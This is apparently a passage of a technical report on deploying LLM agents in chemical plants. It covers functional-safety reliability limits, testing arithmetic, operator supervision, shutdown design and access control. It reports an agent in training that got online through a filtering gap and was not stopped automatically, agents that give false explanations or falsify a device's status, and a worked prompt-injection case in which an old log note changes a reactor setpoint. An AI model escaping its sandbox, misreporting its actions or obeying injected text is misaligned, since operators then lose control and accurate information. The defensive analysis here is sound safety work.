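The draft European rules for medicines compare an AI model with whatever it replaces. In chemical plants, railways and machinery, engineers instead apply absolute limits on how often equipment that protects people may fail. The limits come from IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, which covers electronic systems that detect a dangerous situation and act on it. Most agents are not meant to do that job, but the limits still indicate what "reliable" means in a plant.

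### Safety integrity levels

The example reactor's trip at 110 °C is a safety function of this kind. Engineers estimate how dangerous the process would be without it and how much risk is acceptable, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the permitted failures for each level:

| Level | Failures each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
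|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The limits per use apply to functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average, such as the reactor's trip. The hourly limits apply to functions needed more often or continuously. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 11,000 years. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic. Higher levels also have stricter rules for hardware, software and procedures, because the calculated probability leaves out some kinds of failure.

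AI developers usually report accuracy, whereas the SIL limits are set in dangerous failures per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, contrasts these limits with the 80–99% accuracy that developers typically aim for in AI models. Comparing the two requires knowing how often the model makes a decision. An agent that decides every ten minutes and is right 99% of the time makes about 0.06 mistakes an hour, which is 6,000 times the loosest SIL 1 limit. It could meet that limit only if no more than one in 6,000 of its mistakes were dangerous.

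### Failure-free trials

Suppose an agent fails any one trial with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs so many trials that an agent with failure probability p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

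The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. It takes about 300 failure-free trials to show a failure probability below 1 in 100, the upper limit for SIL 2, and about 3,000 to show one below 1 in 1,000. If the agent fails once, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total, or roughly 470 instead of 300 for the 1 in 100 limit. If the developers change the agent in response, the count starts again.

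Published tests are far smaller. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from a stuck cooling valve in all ten runs, which is compatible with a failure probability as high as 26%. Joo and Kim reported 12 successes in 14 runs on real equipment, which is compatible with a failure probability as high as nearly 40%.

A simulator can run 3,000 trials in less than two days at 52 seconds each, but nobody can break the cooling valve on a real reactor 3,000 times. For a function that runs all the time, the same reasoning requires 3/λ hours of operation without a dangerous failure, where λ is the maximum allowed rate of dangerous failures per hour. Even the loosest SIL 1 limit requires 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. Ten similar plants could together accumulate those hours in under three and a half years.

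The same arithmetic applies to conventional safety software, but its engineers don't rely on trials alone. They write an exact specification, avoid programming features that are hard to verify, and check the code at each stage of development. As Lundteigen explains, the specification of a learned model is only implicit in its training data, and nobody can review the model as they would ordinary code. Engineers therefore have to rely more on test results to show that an agent is reliable than they do for a PLC.

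### Errors over a long task

When an agent handles a fault or plans a day's production, it takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each of 50 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, all 50 succeed together with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

To finish the whole task 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Even that might not be enough for continuous work. An agent that makes a decision every ten minutes makes 144 a day, so at 99.9% accuracy it would make at least one mistake on about 13% of days.

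Real steps are seldom independent. Some errors can be corrected along the way. If a checker detects nine in ten of them and the agent then gets the step right, the 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. Other errors affect every later step. An agent that picks the wrong valve in the third step may carry out the remaining 47 correctly but on the wrong equipment.

Testers therefore have to run whole tasks as well as single steps. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) recommend this for agents that run computer networks and IT services. They also recommend scoring how well an agent recovers and how often people have to step in. In their survey of the field, the evidence was fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change configurations or act in a closed loop. They propose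 requiring stronger evidence and independent checks for each increase in an agent's authority. The power-restoration experiments show why whole runs matter, because agents often found the best plan but sometimes did little or no better than leaving people without power.

### Consistency on simple questions

A model that answers a question correctly once may not do so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18 models with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

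From these answers, the researchers calculated two scores. The first is ordinary single-try accuracy. The second is the probability of giving 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question in a group. If a model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five correct answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the group.

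The last column below shows what the second score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

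Consistency is well below single-try accuracy but well above what independent errors would produce, because the errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Simple multiplication may therefore be too pessimistic about an agent whose task consists of steps it always gets right, and it is far too optimistic if the task includes a step the agent always gets wrong.

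An agent's reliability also depends on how much it reasons. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for 16 correct answers on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Operators who chose the lower setting to get an answer before a plant's reactor trips would need to retest the agent at that setting.

These percentages don't measure how often an agent would fail in a plant, because the researchers selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, and the models had no tools. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so an agent that receives temperatures as numbers may do better than one that reads photographs of gauges. People working alone also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the original questions right.

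### Trials that resemble real use

The 3/p rule holds only for the mix of cases in the test. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 simulated faults, but one real fault in ten is of a kind that nobody simulated, and the agent fails on half of those. Its real failure probability is then about 5%, fifty times the 1 in 1,000 that the test seemed to establish. For this reason, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argued that AI needs testing on cases unlike its training data before anyone compares it with the SIL limits. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, similarly advises using an AI system only in settings where it has been validated.

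Repeating the same few cases doesn't solve the problem. If a tester runs 20 faults 150 times each, the 3,000 results show how much the agent's behaviour varies on those faults but little about how it would handle others. Among the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' test, most groups of four similar questions that had any wrong answers had them on only one question. Success on three similar faults is therefore weak evidence about a fourth. Adding a second model may not help much, because different models often fail on the same case. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

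Test results also stop applying when the agent changes. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, warns that continuously improving a model undermines verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. The plant using the agent may not choose the change. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their final evaluation, Gemini 3.5 Flash had been withdrawn and requests for it redirected to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A plant that relied on the older model would have received answers from one it had never tested.

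A change in the process can have the same effect. If a new catalyst speeds up the reaction, the old trials no longer show whether the agent responds in time. Engineers already treat changes to safety systems this way. According to Lundteigen, changing a setpoint or fitting a sensor with a different range may require them to revise the hazard analysis.

After an update, a plant could repeat its simulated trials within days, but rebuilding a record of real operation would take years. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, a trial that needs three years without a failure will never finish. Plants can delay these replacements by running a fixed version on their own machines. The IET recommends keeping data, algorithms and third-party software under the same strict change control as hardware.

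### Relying on a separate safety system

Many engineers would reply that an agent doesn't need to be this reliable, because other systems catch its mistakes. Du and Chan's design, with a slow LLM above a proven fast controller, is a strong example.

Their argument still needs a limit on the LLM's error δ. They assume that

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε),

which means that errors larger than ε occur with at most probability β(ε). They also allow for a heavy tail, in which very large errors are more common than a normal distribution would suggest. Somebody has to find β, and trials of the LLM lead straight back to the 3/p rule. Engineers can avoid this by relying on a plan checker's fixed limits instead. Du and Chan consider the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's main open problem.

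The reactor also has its separate trip at 110 °C. Every time the temperature reaches that point, it places a demand on the safety system, and an accident follows only if the system fails:

hazard rate = demands per year × probability that the safety system fails on demand.

Lundteigen gives the example of a SIL 2 function that fails once in 200 demands, a probability of 0.005. If the reactor without an agent reaches 110 °C once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, the hazard rate is 0.00025 a year, or one accident in 4,000 years. If an agent's mistakes raise demands to one a year, the rate rises twentyfold to one accident in 200 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. To restore the old rate, the trip would have to fail no more than once in 4,000 demands, which is SIL 3. At one demand a year, the trip would also move into the standard's high-demand category, so engineers would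 have to assess it against the hourly limits.

It doesn't take many mistakes to do this. An agent that decides every ten minutes makes 52,560 decisions a year, so about one dangerous decision in 55,000 is enough to add 0.95 demands a year. Three years of testing without a demand show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below one a year. Showing that it is below 0.05 a year, at the same confidence, takes 60 years without a demand at one plant, or three years at 20 similar plants.

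A separate safety system therefore lowers the reliability that the agent needs, but not to zero. If the company accepts one accident in 1,000 years and the trip fails once in 200 demands, the reactor can have at most 0.2 demands a year. Ordinary faults already account for 0.05, which leaves 0.15 for the agent. Testing whether the agent meets that limit would take 20 years of operation at one plant. A plan checker that stops 19 of every 20 dangerous commands would make the limit easier to meet, because it would cut the 0.95 extra demands a year to about 0.05.

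An agent might also reduce demands by correcting faults before they trigger the trip, as some did in the simulated plants. A pilot project should therefore count demands with and without the agent. Since trips are rare, it should also record how often the reactor passes, say, 100 °C, which would reveal a worsening trend much sooner.

Another weakness of the hazard formula is that it treats the two factors as separate, when an agent could affect both. If an agent that plans maintenance has the trip tested every two years instead of every year, faults stay hidden for longer and the probability of failure roughly doubles. With twenty times as many demands as well, accidents become about 40 times as frequent.

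### What the standards on AI permit

As of early December 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. Lundteigen reads it as not permitting AI in safety functions. *AI at work* (2021) finds limited room for AI at SIL 1, where the standard neither recommends nor advises against using it to correct errors. A manufacturer would still struggle to show that a learned model is simple, predictable and free of design faults. CISA and its partners separately warn against letting LLMs make safety decisions in industrial plants.

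An agent may still choose setpoints on the example reactor, because the trip doesn't depend on the agent. On many machines, however, people are safe only as long as the ordinary controls work correctly. Those controls count as safety functions, and an agent that took them over would have to meet the standard.

In the 1980s, many engineers had similar doubts about replacing hardwired relays with PLCs in safety systems, because software was harder to understand, was easy to change and could contain faults that went unnoticed for years. The industry developed methods to deal with these problems, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. This precedent suggests that the present exclusion of AI need not last. But an engineer can read a PLC program and compare it with a specification, which nobody can yet do with an LLM.

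ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a first step, though it describes methods and doesn't set requirements. It covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. The reactor with an agent and a separate trip is an example of the second. The methods include a supervising function that keeps an AI system within safe limits, much like a plan checker.

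The report also sorts AI into technology classes, by how well it can comply with functional safety standards, and into usage levels, by how much it influences the safety function. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a German commentary on an earlier draft, objects that this scheme leaves out the actual risk of the whole system. The same model in the same role could receive the same rating on a packaging line and on a chemical reactor.

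A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, lists the same three arrangements and specifies that companies should use the document alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 3, contains examples, and its comment period closed in April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to that work. Voting on the first part of the edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC is also revising the guidance on "proven in use", the use of past operating experience as evidence of safety. An agent whose model changes every few months would have trouble building such a record.

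The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software under the standard itself and class II software if it also meets TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. An LLM would probably belong in class III, since no accepted method can verify its behaviour in advance. If the final text keeps this wording, a manufacturer could obtain a SIL for the computer that runs an LLM, but not for the LLM's decisions.

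## Whether people can supervise agents that act quickly

Companies that can't prove an agent reliable will often have a person watch it instead. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand why, decide what to do and intervene before the agent causes damage. Each step takes time, so even a supervisor who makes no mistakes can be too late.

In a September 2026 incident at OpenAI, an agent in training used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but kept going, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

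The example reactor allows far less time, about ten minutes from the moment its cooling valve sticks until the trip. A supervisor can prevent the trip only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act + t_respond < 10 minutes,

where the last term is the time the reactor takes to respond. Suppose an alarm sounds after two minutes, the operator needs five to find the cause and one to choose a remedy, and the temperature takes another three to stop rising once the feed is lower. That makes 11 minutes even if the operator acts instantly, so the safety system trips first. Finding the cause takes longest, so a correct diagnosis from an agent could save more time than a faster alarm.

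### Forty proposals an hour

Suppose seven agents run different parts of a site, and each proposes a change about every ten minutes, which is how often Joo and Kim's software prompted its agents. One operator then receives about 40 proposals an hour and has about 90 seconds to read each one, look at the recent trends, think about what else the change would affect, and accept or reject it.

Control rooms already have limits for answering alarms, which is similar work. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, first published its guide *Alarm Systems* in 1999 and released the fourth edition in 2024. According to Emerson, a supplier of control systems, this guide and two standards set the most an operator can manage in the long run at 12 new alarms an hour. ABB notes that the guide's target for steady operation is less than one alarm every ten minutes. Forty proposals an hour is more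 than three times the maximum and nearly seven times the target.

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Forty proposals an hour is about 6.7 in ten minutes. If proposals counted as alarms, that rate would be too low to start a flood but high enough to prolong one that had started.

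The comparison is inexact because many alarms have a standard response, whereas an operator assessing a proposal has to check somebody else's reasoning, which may take longer, though some proposals are trivial. The alarm limits are also rough guides, based largely on companies' practical experience. But operators may already have little time to spare for agents. The Energy Institute (2011) compared EEMUA's figure of 144 alarms a day with industry averages of 900 to 2,000, and its figure of ten alarms in the busiest ten minutes with 180 to 350 in industry.

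Ninety seconds is also only an average. If proposals arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a proposal:

W = s ρ / (1 − ρ), with ρ = s / 90.

Here s is the average time in seconds a check takes, and ρ is the share of the time the operator is busy. If a check takes 60 seconds, the average wait is two minutes. If it takes 80 seconds, the wait is almost 11 minutes, by which time the reactor with the stuck valve has tripped. An operator who falls behind can catch up only by checking less carefully or leaving some proposals unread.

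A plant can reduce the load by running the plan checker first. If it rejected the same share as in Joo and Kim's runs, 40 proposals would fall to about 24, still twice the alarm limit of 12. To get below that limit, the plant would have to combine proposals, run fewer agents or let them make small changes without asking.

Bilal and colleagues describe how to make unapproved changes to computer networks less risky by applying a change to a small part of the system first and reversing it automatically if the results are bad. A site with four identical reactors could likewise try running one of them at 78 °C. This wouldn't help with an irreversible action, such as adding the wrong ingredient.

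Approving actions one by one can also miss harm that results from several actions combined. OpenAI warned in July 2026 that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough when a model works for hours or days. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, five changes together emptied a vessel, and a person approving them separately would probably have accepted every one. Operators therefore also need a view of the whole run, with every change since the start of the shift plotted beside the levels and temperatures.

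### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that supervising automation is hard because designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. These leftover tasks tend to include the rare and difficult cases. Automation also takes away the everyday work through which operators learned to handle such cases.

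Operators who only monitor a process lose some of their manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, but one who has only watched for months may overshoot and set the process swinging, and then can't tell whether a fault or the correction is causing the swings. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. This problem didn't show in some early automated plants because their supervisors had once run the process by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that the next generation would have the same skills.

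Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that people who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who must suddenly take over from an agent has no such preparation.

People also struggle to monitor automated systems. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making them keep a log didn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

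LLM agents take seconds or minutes to make a decision, so a person has some chance of following it. The agents can also explain their decisions in plain language, but Joo and Kim found that these explanations can be false, so the operator's screen should show the plant's own measurements beside them.

Good control can also hide a fault. Suppose deposits slowly build up in the reactor's cooling jacket and an agent compensates by cutting the feed slightly every hour. The temperature stays at 80 °C, and nobody notices until there is almost no cooling left. Bainbridge recommends that the automation monitor unusual changes in process variables as well as missed targets. On the reactor, that means alarms on the feed rate and valve position as well as on temperature.

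Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if that isn't practical, by practising on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training has to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. Operators of automation that rarely fails may need the most training, because they get the least practice. A company that expects agents to save labour should subtract the cost of this training from the savings.

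### Experiments on people checking AI

Recent studies support much of this argument, though none of those below took place in a control room. The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

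AI can also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without one, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. An operator who learns the job while working with an agent may also be worse at finding errors.

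Other experiments measured how often people reject bad advice. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people, who could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes deliberately wrong. People who consulted the assistant when it was wrong overruled it only about 20% of the time. Small payments and immediate feedback raised that share by 19 percentage points, while a 30-second limit lowered it by 12. Ninety seconds would give a plant operator more time, but running a plant is also more complicated than solving a puzzle.

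Experts catch more of an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When that rating was correct, the least and most experienced radiologists both gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

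Teaching people about AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from an LLM. Doctors who received advice containing errors in three of the cases scored 73% overall, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice throughout.

The design of the task also affects how well people catch errors. Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI system. People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag errors. A control-room screen could have the same effect if operators can accept a proposal with one click but must write a reason for refusing it. In the study, people who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors.

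There is less evidence on agents that take actions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed, which may be a sensible use of their attention. The figures don't include how many harmful actions either group caught.

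Combining people and AI worked well in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025. An AI system rated the risk in each mammogram. Two radiologists read each of the riskiest mammograms, and one radiologist read each of the others. This approach found 29% more cancers than the usual two readings for everyone, with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. The radiologists could examine the images themselves, and the AI gave them more time for the difficult cases.

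A plant could copy that arrangement by sending the operator only the ten riskiest proposals an hour, leaving six minutes for each. It would also need to check a random sample of the others, in case the ranking is wrong.

Safety engineers are already cautious about relying on people. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a plant that claims an alarm system and its operator together fail less than one time in ten has to treat them as a safety-related system under IEC 61508. By the same reasoning, a plant should not assume that a person approving an agent's commands will stop more than nine in ten of the dangerous ones.

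In the earlier reactor calculation, an agent's mistakes added 0.95 demands a year on the safety system, but the company could accept only 0.15. A person who stops nine in ten dangerous commands would cut the extra demands to about 0.1 a year, which is within the limit. A person who stops only half would leave 0.48, more than three times the limit.

### Article 14 and the four grades of authority

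Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
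- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities match the parts of supervision quite closely. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider (which places the system on the market) either builds them in or specifies what the deployer (which uses the system) should do. But the Article doesn't set a maximum workload, a response time or a share of errors that a supervisor must catch. For most systems, it also doesn't require a person to approve each action.

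The Article applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that serves as a safety component in the electricity or gas supply would normally count as high-risk, while one that only chooses setpoints for the example reactor may not, because a separate system trips the reactor. The Article is still a useful test for both. The table applies it to the grades of authority an agent can have.

| Grade | What helps the supervisor | What can make oversight ineffective |
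|---|---|---|
| The agent advises | Ignoring the advice takes no effort | The operator types in whatever the agent suggests |
| The agent acts after approval | Nothing happens until a person decides | Too many proposals turn approval into a habit |
| The agent acts unless vetoed | The operator can cancel before the change | The change goes ahead if nobody reads the message |
| The agent acts alone | The operator can stop the agent and may be able to reverse the change | The operator finds out after the plant has responded |

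Overloading the operator does the most harm when changes take effect unless the operator vetoes them. If each check takes 80 seconds, a proposal waits almost 11 minutes on average before anyone looks at it, so with a ten-minute veto period, many changes would take effect unread. If changes needed approval, they would wait, which is safer for an optional change to 78 °C but not for an urgent cut in the feed.

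People can still oversee an agent effectively when it acts alone if its limits are narrow, an independent alarm monitors the result and the operator can return the control loop to its old setting. The most important part of their supervision then happens beforehand, when they choose the limits.

A company could test its oversight by putting wrong proposals into a simulator and counting how many its operators reject at a realistic pace. It should do this only in the simulator. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

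### Stopping an agent and making a plant safe

The AI Act's requirement of a halt in a safe state combines two tasks, stopping the AI and leaving the equipment in a condition that harms nobody. AI developers have made progress on stopping the AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central stop for research models. This stop halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it in more detail.

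The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that monitoring software sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop, and that the system then refuses that job's next request for model output. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, all the research jobs it controls lose access to the models until it works again.

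A shutdown within 35 seconds would be quick enough for the reactor, which heats up by 3 °C a minute and so by less than 2 °C in that time. But the 35 seconds are counted only from when somebody decides to stop the model. The shutdown system covers OpenAI's own research, while OpenAI's customer services have separate arrangements, so a plant that uses one of its models can't count on the same speed.

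Stopping the model also doesn't stop the reaction. If an agent is moving the reactor's cooling from one pump to another and is halted after switching off the first pump but before starting the second, the reactor has no cooling. Refusing all further output is a good default for a research job, where the worst result is usually lost work. In a plant, something else has to take control the moment the agent is halted.

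A stop button for an industrial agent should therefore start a sequence that doesn't depend on the model:

1. The plant's own software blocks new commands from the agent, so the stop works even if the connection to the model's supplier is down.
2. The PLC completes or reverses the step in progress, in this case by starting the second pump.
3. If the plant is still outside its normal limits, the fixed fallback routine for faults takes over.
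4. The operator receives the recent commands, the valve positions and the active alarms, all taken from the plant's records.

Human operators are the last choice for handling a failure because they need time to take over. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If a process has to keep running, like an aircraft in flight, a person can stabilise it only if it can safely go several minutes without intervention. Well-practised emergency actions can provide some of that time. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

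An operator may need 15 to 30 minutes to get a full picture of the plant, so the fixed routine should be able to keep the reactor safe for at least half an hour without human decisions. If a plant removes its old controls once the agent seems to work, it loses the kind of fallback that Google kept in its data centres.

Developers are also trying to make models easier to stop. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, would have the company's models fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The code is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

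Such a rule might have stopped the home agent that falsified a plug's status. But a model may not follow its code perfectly, so the block on its commands has to work even when the model breaks that code. In a plant, an agent that can't complete a task also has to hand it over. If it reaches a forbidden limit halfway through the pump change and simply abandons the task, it obeys the rule but leaves the reactor as hot as a badly timed stop would.

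Engineers can look for such dangers in a simulator before an agent runs the plant. For a sequence of five commands, they can stop the agent after each of the first four and see whether the fixed routine brings the reactor to a safe state.

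## Limiting what an agent can reach

Plants can also limit what an agent reads, which programs it can run and which machines its commands can reach. These limits can prevent the agent from sending a bad command that a supervisor might not notice in time to stop.

### How access becomes a physical risk

Suppose a chemical company has an office agent that keeps customers' orders on schedule. It runs on the business network, at the top of the Purdue model, and has no direct connection to the reactor, but it can edit the order database. Every hour, the scheduling software reads that database and calculates how much each reactor must make, and a supervisory computer turns the result into a feed rate for the PLC. If the agent enters an order for 500 tonnes instead of 50, the feed may rise to its upper limit within the hour, although the agent never sent a command to a machine. Engineers therefore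 have to follow every such link to its end to find out what an agent can reach, including links through programs that contain no AI.

The agent's credentials, the passwords or digital keys it logs in with, determine where these chains can begin. An installer in a hurry might give the agent an engineer's login, which may allow it to rewrite the PLC's program as well as change a setpoint. Credentials can also leak. If someone finds a key in an old email a month after it was issued, it will probably still work if it was valid for a year, but not if it expired after 15 minutes.

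Tools can give an agent more access than their names suggest. A tool for reading temperatures is fairly harmless if it can only return a number. But if it runs any database query the agent writes, it may also be able to change or delete records.

### A maintenance note misread as an order

Documents can affect a plant too, because an agent acts on what it reads. Suppose a technician testing the example reactor's cooling writes in the maintenance log, "Hold reactor at 70 °C until further notice." The test ends the next day, but the note stays in the log. Two weeks later, an operator asks the agent to reduce by-product overnight. The agent searches the log for advice on temperature, finds the note and lowers the setpoint from 80 to 70 °C. The reaction slows, and the batch is unfinished when the morning shift arrives.

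A colleague would probably have checked the date. An LLM can make this mistake because it receives the operator's request and the note as one text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. Security engineers use the term "prompt injection" for inserting text in the hope that an agent will mistake it for an instruction. CISA and its partner agencies list it among the risks that AI brings to industrial plants.

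A misread note can also give its writer powers that the plant never granted. If a contractor may write in the log but not touch the controls, an agent that obeys the log in effect lets the contractor change the temperature. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* calls such an agent a "confused deputy". Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published the guide in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

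They recommend filters that look for malicious instructions and a clear ranking of instructions, so that the operator's request outranks anything in a document. But they expect controls on inputs to solve only part of the problem. A filter would probably let the technician's note through because it isn't malicious.

Separating the agent that reads from the one that acts is a stronger defence, and the guide suggests roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". On the reactor, the reading agent could search the log, but its only output would be a form giving the equipment, the proposed value and the date of the source. Ordinary software would reject old notes. A second agent, which never sees the log, would send the setpoint, and the plan checker would refuse anything outside 78 to 82 °C. Even if every other defence failed, this range would prevent the note from moving the setpoint by more than 2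 °C. The approach works less well when the output is free text, such as a shift report, because a numerical range check cannot detect a misleading sentence.

### The 2025 principles for plants

In their December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and that it can give operators plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety. The warning clearly covers the reactor's trip at 110 °C, and probably the decision to restart after a trip. Whether it covers a choice between 78 and 80 °C is less clear.

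The agencies' main advice on networks is to send data out of the control network instead of giving the AI system access to it. The plant copies its readings to a separate area, where the AI system can use them but has no standing connection back to the controllers. If the link carries data in only one direction, an agent cannot send the reactor a command through it, even if an intruder has taken over the agent. But the agent can then only advise, and an operator has to enter any change by hand.

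Sending data off site is also risky. CISA points out that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information keep their value for years and are very useful to attackers. The knowledge graph of an agent that handles faults contains much of this material. A company that uploads the graph to a cloud service protects its controllers from the agent but exposes this information. Running the model on site avoids the upload.

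A plant may also acquire an AI connection without deciding to, because some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work. The agencies advise buyers to require suppliers to disclose such features and where the models run, and to ask whether the product works without a constant connection. The operator should be able to switch the AI off.

Where AI does control equipment, the agencies want companies to limit how much it does without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control at preset thresholds. On the reactor, for instance, the PLC could go back to its standard 80 °C if the checker rejected three of the agent's commands within an hour. Logs should record the agent under its own identity so that investigators can tell its changes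 from an operator's.

The principles are voluntary. CISA also advises companies to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. For many control tasks, that would be model predictive control.

### The 2026 guide to agentic AI

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies wrote the May 2026 guide for office IT and refer readers to the earlier principles for governing AI in plants. But the guide is also meant for operators of critical infrastructure, and most of its advice applies to plants too. The agencies sort the risks into five classes, illustrated here with the reactor.

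| Class of risk | Meaning | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task requires | An agent that should only adjust the temperature can also change the feed |
| Design and configuration | The system has a weak set-up, such as permissions that it checks only at start-up | The agent can still change setpoints after the operator has withdrawn its permission |
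| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or somebody manipulates it | An agent told to avoid stoppages keeps postponing the test of the trip |
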